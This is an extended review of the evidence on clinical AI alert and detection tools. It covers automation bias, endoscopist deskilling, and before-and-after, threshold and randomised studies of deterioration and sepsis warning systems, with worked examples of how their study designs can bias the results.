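### Finding automation bias in real use

Planted errors are far more common than real ones should be. Both mammography experiments with altered suggestions used an error rate of 30%, and Qazi's physicians could see errors in half of their cases. This exaggerates the average harm. A hospital can correct for that with the kind of calculation used for Dratsch's readers, but it can't calculate how the error rate affects trust. A radiologist who spots several mistakes in an hour may start checking everything, but after 500 correct suggestions in a row may accept a wrong one without checking it. Experiments could therefore also understate how readily clinicians follow a rare error.

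The lack of consequences could also bias the results in either direction. Radiologists may take less care over old mammograms than over those of a patient waiting for a result. But in an experiment they work without the phone calls and backlog that could tempt them to accept the software's answer.

Some evidence comes from ordinary care, mostly about older software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. This acceptance rate is lower than in most of the experiments, but these errors entered real patients' records.

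El Arab and colleagues' review contained only one probable event from live use of newer tools. Sánchez reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Like incident reports, claims depend on someone suspecting the software.

Hospitals could look for cases of automation bias themselves, but a doctor who follows wrong advice agrees with the AI. Hospitals therefore can't find these cases directly from the override rate (the share of outputs that clinicians reject) or by reviewing every case in which the clinician and the AI disagreed.

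Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. Radiologists catch 30 of the errors, accept the other 20, and reject 40 correct readings. A review of all 70 disagreements would miss the 20 errors that reached patients, because those are among the 930 agreements. A second radiologist who reread a random sample of 100 agreements, without seeing the software's output, would encounter about two of these errors.

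A change in the override rate can still be a useful warning if the hospital also measures the software's accuracy. The best evidence would come from recording clinicians' first judgements, as planned for the next trial at SickKids. DECIDE-AI requires early studies to report whether users changed their minds. Sánchez proposes using override rates, disagreement rates and tests of clinicians working without AI as safety indicators in routine use, but nobody has yet shown that tracking these indicators prevents harm.

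### Endoscopists working without the software

Tests of clinicians working without AI matter because their own skill is the backup when the software fails. Most of the direct evidence that AI can weaken that skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The study covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the live video. The researchers looked only at procedures that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

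Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced and had already learned to work alone.

The centres were still using the software for some patients, and those examined without it may have differed from the patients who came before. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection (an odds ratio of 0.69), but they did not assign patients at random. A seasonal change or a heavier workload could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the drop lasted, and the study can't show whether doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when they expected the software to help.

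Even if the loss is real, patients could still gain overall. Sánchez also cites a randomised trial in which similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If a clinic gained 14.4 points with the software on and lost 6 with it off, it would come out ahead as long as it used the software in more than about 29% of procedures:

6 ÷ (14.4 + 6) = 0.29

The two figures come from different doctors and patients. In a second trial, the gain was only about 9 points, which would raise the break-even point to about 41%. The calculation also assumes that the software keeps working. If it failed unnoticed, doctors would think they had its help while relying on their own weakened detection. A clinic could prepare for this by having each doctor do some procedures without the software and tracking the detection rate, although those patients would lose any benefit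 the software offers.

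## Before-and-after and threshold studies of patient outcomes

Most automation-bias experiments use old or simulated cases, so they can't show whether a tool prevents deaths or causes them. Many hospitals switch a tool on without random assignment, and researchers then have to find a fair comparison. Four designs are common:

| Design | Comparison group | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Earlier patients at the same hospital | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
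| Difference-in-differences | Earlier patients, plus patients on wards that never had the tool | The two sets of wards may have been changing at different rates |
| Staggered rollout | Patients at hospitals still waiting for the tool | Other improvements may arrive along with the tool |
| Regression discontinuity | Patients whose scores fell just short of the alert threshold | The result applies only near the threshold |

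In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues did not accept before-and-after comparisons without a control group as evidence of cause and effect. Several of the controlled estimates in their review showed no effect or were imprecise.

### Earlier patients as the comparison

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a UK hospital that installed an automatic alarm on two ward areas. The alarm sent abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. Before the change, 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) died, and afterwards 147 of 2,263 (6.5%) died.

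The alarm may have caused that fall of about a fifth, but a milder winter or better staffing could also have caused it. If a hospital buys a warning system after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whether or not the system works.

Researchers can allow for a trend that began before a tool's launch by forecasting what would have happened without the tool. Boussina and colleagues did this for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that sends advisories to emergency department nurses. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two US emergency departments and compared monthly outcomes after launch with the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), includes this study among three non-randomised studies that reported lower mortality. The reviewers rated two of the three at moderate risk of bias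 and one at serious risk.

A forecast can't account for a new sepsis policy that starts in the same month as the tool. The advisories may also change which patients count as having sepsis. Suppose an emergency department has 1,000 patients with recognised sepsis, of whom 100 die. After launch, doctors also recognise 200 milder cases that they would previously have missed, of whom four die, as they would have without the tool. The death rate falls from 10% to 8.7% (104 of 1,200), although the tool prevented no deaths.

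### Wards without the alerts

CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which general medicine patients will die or need intensive care. It updates each patient's risk every hour and pages the doctors and the charge nurse about high-risk patients. Unity Health Toronto's announcement, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), led with a 26% fall in unanticipated deaths after the hospital began using the tool.

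That 26% comes from the before-and-after comparison. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) also compared general medicine with medical subspecialty wards that had no alerts, using difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, wards with the tool) − (after − before, wards without it)

If deaths fell from 20 to 15 per 1,000 on the wards with alerts and from 20 to 18 on the others, the estimated effect of the alerts would be 5 − 2, or three fewer deaths per 1,000. The other two of the five deaths avoided would probably have been avoided without the alerts.

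In Toronto, this comparison was too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect. The study had 13,649 general medicine admissions but only 8,470 on the comparison wards. If 2% of the comparison patients died, split evenly between the two periods, there would be about 85 deaths in each period. With counts that small, chance alone could make the second count a quarter lower or a third higher. The tool may well have saved lives, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests.

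Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two sets of wards would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*, report that CHARTwatch went fully live in October 2020, when general medicine was mainly responsible for ward patients with COVID-19. The hospital had moved patients and created new clinical teams, so general medicine was probably changing in ways that the subspecialty wards were not.

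The choice of outcome may also have made the tool look more effective. The study counted deaths outside palliative care, and CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of patients newly rated as high risk. If 20 patients per 1,000 would have died outside palliative care, and the list leads the team to take over care of two of them, the count falls by 10% with no life saved. Those two patients may have had a much better death, but counting all deaths would show whether more patients survived.

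Staff seem to have responded to the alerts. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that staff checked vital signs as often as recommended after 65% of alerts in the first months and after 74% in early 2022.

### Hospitals waiting their turn

Kaiser Permanente Northern California introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. The model sends an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. Ward staff did not see the scores. Instead, specially trained nurses working remotely read the flagged patient's record and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The rapid response nurses were available at all hours and had no regular patients.

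In a staggered rollout, researchers can compare hospitals with and without the programme in the same month. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) used scores calculated from stored records to identify patients at hospitals not yet running the programme who would have triggered an alert. The patient died within 30 days of the alert in 15.8% of 15,487 hospitalisations at hospitals running the programme, compared with 20.4% of 28,462 in the comparison group.

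Those raw figures give a relative risk of 0.77. Adjusting for severity of illness, hospital and general change over time raised it to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), so nearly a third of the apparent benefit came from other differences. The remaining benefit is still large, at about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. Across roughly 153,000 hospitalisations a year, that is about 460 deaths, fewer than the paper's figure of 520.

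Unadjusted death rates fell at all 19 hospitals, but a general decline in deaths over time would produce the same pattern at every hospital, because the period after launch is always later than the period before. Escobar also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. This probably favoured the programme slightly, because every hospital had launched it by the end of the study.

Only the first three hospitals started the programme in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 according to geography and when the setup teams were available. Escobar also found no clinically significant difference in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes in care directives, so it isn't clear which staff actions saved lives. Escobar acknowledges that a broad change in hospital culture could be the explanation.

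Deaths hardly fell among patients who never triggered an alert (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence that care wasn't also improving for everyone else. But their intensive care admissions fell by 6%, which the alerts can't directly explain. Perhaps the rapid response nurses had time to help them as well, or doctors' habits were changing across the hospitals.

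### Either side of the alert threshold

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score from 0 to 100 for general ward patients. Epic's software recalculates it every 15 minutes from 31 measures in the patient's record. At Stanford Hospital, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert when the score reached 65. They were asked to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but were not required to give any particular treatment.

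A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.2, and a small difference in one measurement could decide which of them triggers the alert. A regression discontinuity study uses this accident in place of random assignment:

effect at the threshold = expected outcome just above 65 − expected outcome just below 65

Too few patients score almost exactly 65, the threshold, to compare them directly. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of 65, giving more weight to patients closer to it, and measured the gap between the two lines at that score. Their cohort had 9,938 patients, but the main result depends on the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of 65.

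| Outcome at Stanford | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Intensive care transfer alone | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The design has a big advantage over a before-and-after study, because a milder winter or better staffing would affect patients on both sides of the threshold. Patients just above and just below 65 were similar in age and other illnesses, and scores did not cluster suspiciously on either side. When the researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff could not see, the difference at 65 was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 9.1). If a flaw in the method had produced a false 10-point fall, a similar fall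 should have appeared in those patients too.

But the estimate is fragile, because its confidence interval began to include zero when Gallo and colleagues included patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The result also provides little evidence about a patient with a score of 85, whom doctors would probably recognise as very ill without an alert.

### Two opposite meanings of a rapid response call

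RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, used the same index to send alerts straight to the rapid response team's mobile devices when a score passed 60. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software sent no alert if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

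The system tried the index at its main teaching hospital, then extended it to ten other hospitals. The resulting before-and-after study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

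| | Stanford | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 11 |
| Alert threshold | 65 | 60 |
| Who received the alert | The patient's nurse and physician | The rapid response team |
| A rapid response call counted as | A bad outcome | The way the tool was meant to work |
| Change in deaths, in percentage points | −0.4, not significant | −4.5 before adjustment |

If researchers had judged the New Jersey programme by Stanford's composite outcome, the 12-point rise in calls could have made it look harmful. Fewer calls at Stanford are also hard to interpret. The nurse and physician may have treated the problem early, so the patient no longer needed the team, or their meeting may have reassured them when they should have called for help. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a precise estimate of the effect on deaths, but Stanford's estimate ranges from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more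 deaths per 100 patients near the threshold.

The New Jersey result has a more useful outcome but a weaker comparison. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it. The later patients were therefore at somewhat lower risk to begin with, and they may also have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Pennic describes the 18% as a fall in mortality, but it is a fall in the odds of death. From a starting mortality of 23.1%, it would reduce mortality to about 19.8%, a relative fall of 14%.

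RWJBarnabas was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system when it began validating the index in February 2023, and it expected to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If the baseline period at some hospitals included the months after the switch, deaths may have fallen partly because staff got used to the new system.

The extra calls probably can't account for the whole improvement. Per 100 patients, about 12 more stays included a call and, after adjustment, about 3.3 fewer patients died. To explain it all, more than one in four of the extra calls would have had to save a life. Earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway may also have contributed. RWJBarnabas Health also credits staff education and greater awareness.

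### A less accurate score with better results

The results of these outcome studies are surprising because the Epic index is less accurate than some other warning scores. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out by hand, did better than the Epic index. The best was eCART, another machine-learning model.

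| | Epic Deterioration Index | National Early Warning Score | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.808 | 0.831 | 0.895 |
| Median warning at the high-risk threshold | 1 hour | 8 hours | 11 hours |

In relative terms, the hand-calculated score's PPV was at least 20% higher than that of Epic's index. At the moderate and high-risk thresholds, eCART's PPV was more than 60% higher than the index's.

In *Epic deterioration index falls short* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson replied that the index had outperformed simpler scores in a Vanderbilt study, and cited results from Stanford and from RWJBarnabas's first six months. The Vanderbilt study is relevant to accuracy. The other two show that hospitals may get good results with the index, but not that another score would have done worse. If the benefit at RWJBarnabas came mostly from sending a team to more patients, its hospitals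 might have saved as many lives with the older score, or more.

Epic's spokesperson said that death rates among patients transferred to intensive care fell by nearly 30% at RWJBarnabas. But if alerts lead doctors to transfer patients who are less ill, that rate will fall even if the same number of people die. Deaths among all high-risk patients, as in the later study, are a better measure.

### Groups formed by how staff responded

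TREWS prompts a clinician to confirm or reject each sepsis alert. A 2022 study by its developers monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals and analysed 6,877 flagged patients who had sepsis. Those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly were less likely to die than the rest.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study has no group treated without TREWS. It compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts they confirmed slowly or not at all, and clinicians do not choose at random which alerts to confirm.

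Suppose an alert fires for 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Confirming the alert promptly doesn't change either risk, but clinicians do so for 400 of the obvious cases and only 200 of the confusing ones.

| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 400, with 40 deaths | 100, with 10 deaths |
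| Confusing cases | 200, with 40 deaths | 300, with 60 deaths |
| Death rate | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to reduce deaths by 24%, although it saved nobody. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, such as blood pressure, but the record seldom includes a clinician's reason for hesitating. The bias can also make a helpful tool appear useless if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

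Taj and colleagues declined to combine the TREWS and COMPOSER results. The TREWS result estimates the effect of responding to an alert, while the COMPOSER result estimates the effect of introducing a tool, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy one.

A 2026 study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same problem. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours were the "AI-guided" group, and the rest were the "usual care" group. About 15 patients (1.06%) in the AI-guided group and about 31 (2.07%) in the usual care group had a cardiac arrest.

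Timing adds another bias, because patients have to stay well enough until staff can reassess them. Someone who has a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone has come, could be counted in the usual-care group. If 15 of the 31 arrests in that group happened too soon for staff to respond, removing them would eliminate the difference. Researchers can avoid this bias by forming the groups when the alert fires.

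### Separating the model from the response team

A warning programme usually adds people as well as software. Kaiser had remote nurses and dedicated rapid response nurses, Stanford had a structured meeting, and New Jersey sent a team to the bedside. The New Jersey study's senior author said the reduction in deaths was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", according to RWJBarnabas Health.

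With invented figures for deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, the two effects could look like this:

| | Usual ward response | Dedicated response team |
|---|---|---|
| Existing warning score | 200 | 170 |
| AI model | 195 | 165 |

A hospital that replaces its existing score with the AI model and its usual response with a dedicated team has 35 fewer deaths. The model accounts for only five of them, but a before-and-after study would measure just the total. To find the model's share, the hospital would have to keep the team and change the score used to alert it. The two scores should trigger about the same number of alerts a day, because otherwise the hospital would also be testing the effect of the team visiting more or fewer patients.

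None of the studies from Kaiser, Stanford or New Jersey made that comparison. After the introduction of the simpler vital-signs alarm that Subbe and colleagues studied, deaths fell by about a fifth, the same as the unadjusted relative fall in New Jersey. The patients were very different and both comparisons are weak, but the similarity is a reason not to attribute the whole result to the AI model.

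Adding nurses doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Singh, Laud and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Implementing a Commercial Electronic Early Warning System on Outcomes*, studied 53,229 hospitalisations at a 700-bed US hospital. Critical-care nurses watched the scores remotely around the clock and contacted bedside nurses when a patient's risk rose, much as at Kaiser. Deaths, rapid response calls and cardiac arrest calls did not change significantly. Deaths were unlikely to fall without more calls or some other change in care.

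Hospitals can study a model's alerts separately from other parts of a programme without random assignment. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units. The software generated alerts for two groups of patients, but sent them to nurses and physicians or a rapid response team for only one group. This let the researchers identify high-risk patients in the same way in both groups, though the groups may have differed in other respects. The design measures what happens when staff receive the model's alerts, but not whether alerts from a simpler score would have worked as well.

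Stanford's threshold study separates the effect of the alert from that of hospital-wide changes in training or culture, since these changes affected patients on both sides of the threshold. Gallo and colleagues present their result as the combined effect of the alert and the meeting that followed, because the study can't separate the two.

### When these studies support a claim of safety

Better outcomes among flagged patients are evidence of benefit, but a safety claim also has to cover the patients the tool did not flag. Their care could get worse if the response team is busy with a flagged patient, or if a low score reassures a nurse who would otherwise have been worried. The New Jersey study covered only high-risk patients, so it can't show whether care got worse for anyone else.

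Kaiser's study is stronger on this point. Among the 504,889 hospitalisations without an alert, the confidence interval rules out a relative increase in deaths of more than 2%. That is good evidence that the programme did not do much harm by drawing staff away from other patients. But Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff, so its study did not test the risk that low scores would reassure staff at a hospital that displays them in every patient's record.

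The confidence interval matters more than the absence of a significant difference. The Stanford study found no significant change in deaths, but the interval includes an increase that any hospital would consider disastrous. The result doesn't show that the tool is safe, though it doesn't suggest that the tool is dangerous. A hospital should decide in advance how large an increase in deaths or missed deterioration it needs to rule out, then check whether the study has enough patients to do so.

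Non-randomised studies are most convincing when they compare patients treated over the same period, form the groups before staff respond, and find similar results using designs with different weaknesses. Kaiser's rollout meets the first two conditions fairly well for its own programme. The threshold and before-and-after studies of the Epic index point in a favourable direction, but they measured different things and don't confirm each other on deaths. Randomised trials such as CONCERN's can remove more of the doubt.

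Even a convincing result applies only to the programme the hospital ran. A buyer that installs Epic's index but has no rapid response team at night can't assume it will get New Jersey's results. It would need to measure deaths among its own patients, including those who never trigger an alert.

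## Randomised trials of hospital warning systems

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the alerts, so changes in staffing or training should affect both groups about equally. An alert about one patient can change how nurses and doctors treat the other patients in their care, which is a problem for the obvious method of randomising patients.

### Wards instead of patients

When a ward gets alerts for half of its patients, the nurses may start checking everyone more often after a few weeks. If the alerts cut deaths from 20 to 16 per 1,000, and patients without alerts get half of that benefit, deaths among them fall to 18. The trial then measures two deaths avoided per 1,000 instead of four. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a UCLA trial that randomised patients, where 25 of the 249 clinicians saw patients from both groups.

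Researchers can limit this spillover by randomising whole wards or hospitals, known as clusters. They lose precision, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines and tend to have similar outcomes. In a simple cluster trial, the number of patients needed goes up by this factor:

design effect = 1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With 350 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 4.5, so those 350 patients provide about as much information as 78 patients randomised individually. Recruiting more patients on the same wards helps much less than adding wards. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* describes a trial with only two wards. The wards switched between types of monitoring during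 the trial, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the monitoring from other differences between the wards.

Spillover still occurs when staff move between wards. A nurse who has learned from alerts on one ward may be more watchful when she covers a shift on a ward without them, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. When patients move, researchers have to decide which group to count them in.

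In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool, and the hospitals switch it on one after another in random order. With four hospitals and five periods, it looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to switch | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Second | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Third | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Fourth | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

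Kaiser's rollout was staggered in the same way, but managers chose most of the order. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the protocol for a Swedish trial, lists the fact that every site eventually gets the intervention as a strength of this design. The design's weakness is that more hospitals use the tool in later periods, so researchers have to separate its effect from any general improvement over the year. Four hospitals can switch in only 24 different orders, so even if the order used gave the most favourable result of all 24, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

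### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN, a system that infers nurses' worry from how they keep records, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units, in four hospitals belonging to two US health systems. Within each health system, a computer randomly assigned half of the units to show the CONCERN score and half to usual care.

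On units with the score, a green, yellow or red icon appeared on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon didn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. One hospital system ran the trial from October 2020 and the other from October 2021, each for a year.

The hazard ratios below compare the rate of each event in the two groups. A ratio of 0.64 means the rate was 36% lower with CONCERN.

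| What happened first | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned intensive care transfer | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) |

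The headline result published from the CONCERN trial was a 35.6% lower risk of death. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays averaged 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without it. Rossetti and colleagues call this an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%.

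Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter. The trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed these transfers among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that patients were rescued earlier. That may be right, but they would presumably have counted a decrease as a success too.

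#### How an effect that large could arise

The system may simply work. Nurses often notice that a patient looks wrong before the vital signs change, and they record it in comments that other staff rarely view, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A red icon that brings a doctor to the bedside a day earlier could save lives, and some of the patients saved would go to intensive care.

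CONCERN's 36% reduction is large for a coloured icon with no required response, though the confidence interval includes reductions as small as 22%. Kaiser's programme, in which specially trained nurses followed up the alerts, was associated with a 16% reduction. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites CoMET, another randomised trial of a passively displayed AI risk score, which did not improve outcomes.

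Part of the effect may come from how the researchers counted deaths. The rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay seems to count once, under the first outcome that occurred. A patient who went to intensive care and died there a week later would count as a transfer, not a death. If CONCERN led staff to move some dying patients to intensive care without saving them, the death count in its group would still fall.

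This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. Nearly 2,100 patients in each group had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or a transfer first. If 10% of them later died in each group, total deaths would be about 390 with CONCERN and 473 without it, and the death rate before adjustment would still be 30% lower with CONCERN. The benefit would disappear if 18% of those patients died in the CONCERN group, compared with 10% under usual care.

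Resuscitation orders could also have affected the number of deaths counted. The trial excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the trial's outcomes. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, that patient's death might not be counted in the CONCERN group. At the usual-care death rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths instead of 181, so about 130 deaths would have had to be excluded this way to explain the whole difference.

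The confidence interval may also be too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues say that they accounted for clustering, but the interval is about as wide as it would be if the 446 deaths were not clustered by unit at all. With about 820 stays per unit, an intracluster correlation of 0.001 would widen the interval by roughly a third and still leave a clear benefit, but a correlation of 0.01 would widen it enough to include no effect. The true correlation is probably small, because death is a rare outcome, and the researchers could settle this by publishing it.

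#### What a replication should check

A second trial should count every death within a fixed period of admission, such as 30 days, regardless of what happened to the patient first or whether there was a resuscitation order. The count should include deaths after discharge, because when a system shortens stays, some patients who would have died in hospital can die elsewhere instead.

A trial should also analyse patients in the group of the unit that first admitted them. In CONCERN, the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it happened. If a patient spent five days on a CONCERN ward, moved to a usual-care unit and died the next day, the death could therefore be counted in the usual-care group. Twelve of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine in the CONCERN group. The researchers adjusted for time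 in intensive care, but analysing patients by first unit would avoid relying on that adjustment.

Future trials should take place in hospitals that are new to the software. Kim and colleagues point out that the trial took place largely where CONCERN's developers had built it, and nurses elsewhere may keep records differently. Researchers should record what staff did after a red score, since the published results don't show which actions saved lives. They should also track how full intensive care is. In *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu is enthusiastic about the system but would add intensive care beds before installing it.

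### Sepsis trials and what they measured

Four randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured quite different outcomes. The figures come from reviews by Taj and colleagues and by Kosmidis and colleagues. In each pair, the result without the new alert comes first.

| Trial | Treatment speed | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Thai emergency department, randomised by cluster | Antibiotics within an hour: 60.1% to 68.4%; median time: 50 to 46 minutes | No mortality benefit reported |
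| US emergency department, 598 patients | Time to antibiotics: 3.0 to 2.3 hours | Days alive and out of hospital, out of 28: 22.5 to 24.1 |
| Shimabukuro and colleagues, 142 intensive care patients | Not among the main results | Hospital stay: 13.0 to 10.3 days; deaths 12.4 percentage points lower |
| Scott and colleagues, 1,331 visits to four children's emergency departments | Early sepsis treatment: 38.9% to 39.0%; no material change in time to antibiotics | No material change in shock within 24 hours |

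The Thai trial shows only that patients got antibiotics sooner. Its two timing results describe the same modest change, although the first looks much bigger. When many patients get antibiotics around the one-hour mark, treating each a few minutes sooner moves many of them from "late" to "on time". Four minutes is unlikely to make a measurable difference to survival.

The 598-patient trial found a gain of about 42 minutes and a benefit to patients, who averaged 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital. This measure combines survival with length of stay. A patient who goes home after five days and stays well scores 23, and one who dies in hospital without leaving scores zero. The average gain could mean that everyone went home about a day and a half sooner, or that about seven more patients in every 100 survived. The alert also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the trial can't separate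 the model's contribution from the pharmacist's.

Shimabukuro's trial had the fewest patients and reported the largest benefit. Each group had about 71 patients, so the 12.4-point difference amounts to about nine deaths, and a few more or fewer deaths would change the result considerably. The trial compared the software with an existing rule-based detector, which is closer to the choice a hospital faces than a comparison with no alert. But the new system also phoned the charge nurse, and the call may have contributed as much to the benefit as the model did.

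Scott's trial had the stepped-wedge layout shown earlier. According to *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), the researchers expected more children to get treatment before they went into shock. The software ran throughout, but staff saw its output only after their department had switched. Sepsis was already a concern for every child in the analysis, so doctors may have learned little from the alert. The trial included only four departments, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

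Randomised trials can also test a model's accuracy. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe a Swedish trial that assigned 305 intensive care patients to sepsis alerts or standard care. The model made predictions for both groups, so the researchers could measure its accuracy in the standard care group, where the alerts were hidden.

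Pooled estimates look more impressive than the individual trials. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts and found a 29% lower risk of death. Only six were randomised. The analysis started from the results of the other 30 and updated them with the six trials, so bias in the non-randomised studies carries over into the pooled estimate. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found one randomised trial among 22 studies.

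### Antibiotics for patients without infection

A faster response to sepsis alerts can harm people who don't have sepsis. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and *C. difficile* infection, and unnecessary use encourages resistance. Sepsis treatment often includes large volumes of fluid, which can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. A doctor who wrongly accepts that a patient has sepsis may also stop looking for the actual cause of the patient's low blood pressure, such as internal bleeding.

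The sepsis tool in the earlier example had 1,160 false alerts per 10,000 admissions. If doctors gave antibiotics after one in ten of those alerts, 116 patients without sepsis would get them. Some would have a milder infection that needed treatment anyway, but the rest would face the risks of antibiotics with no benefit. If the trial's main result measured time to antibiotics only among patients with sepsis, it would include none of these 116 patients.

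To detect this harm, researchers have to follow everyone the tool monitors and count how many start antibiotics but turn out to have no infection. Kosmidis and colleagues list no such measure among the outcomes of Shimabukuro's or Scott's trial. The 598-patient trial reported no increase in potentially harmful interventions, though a trial of that size could easily miss an uncommon harm.

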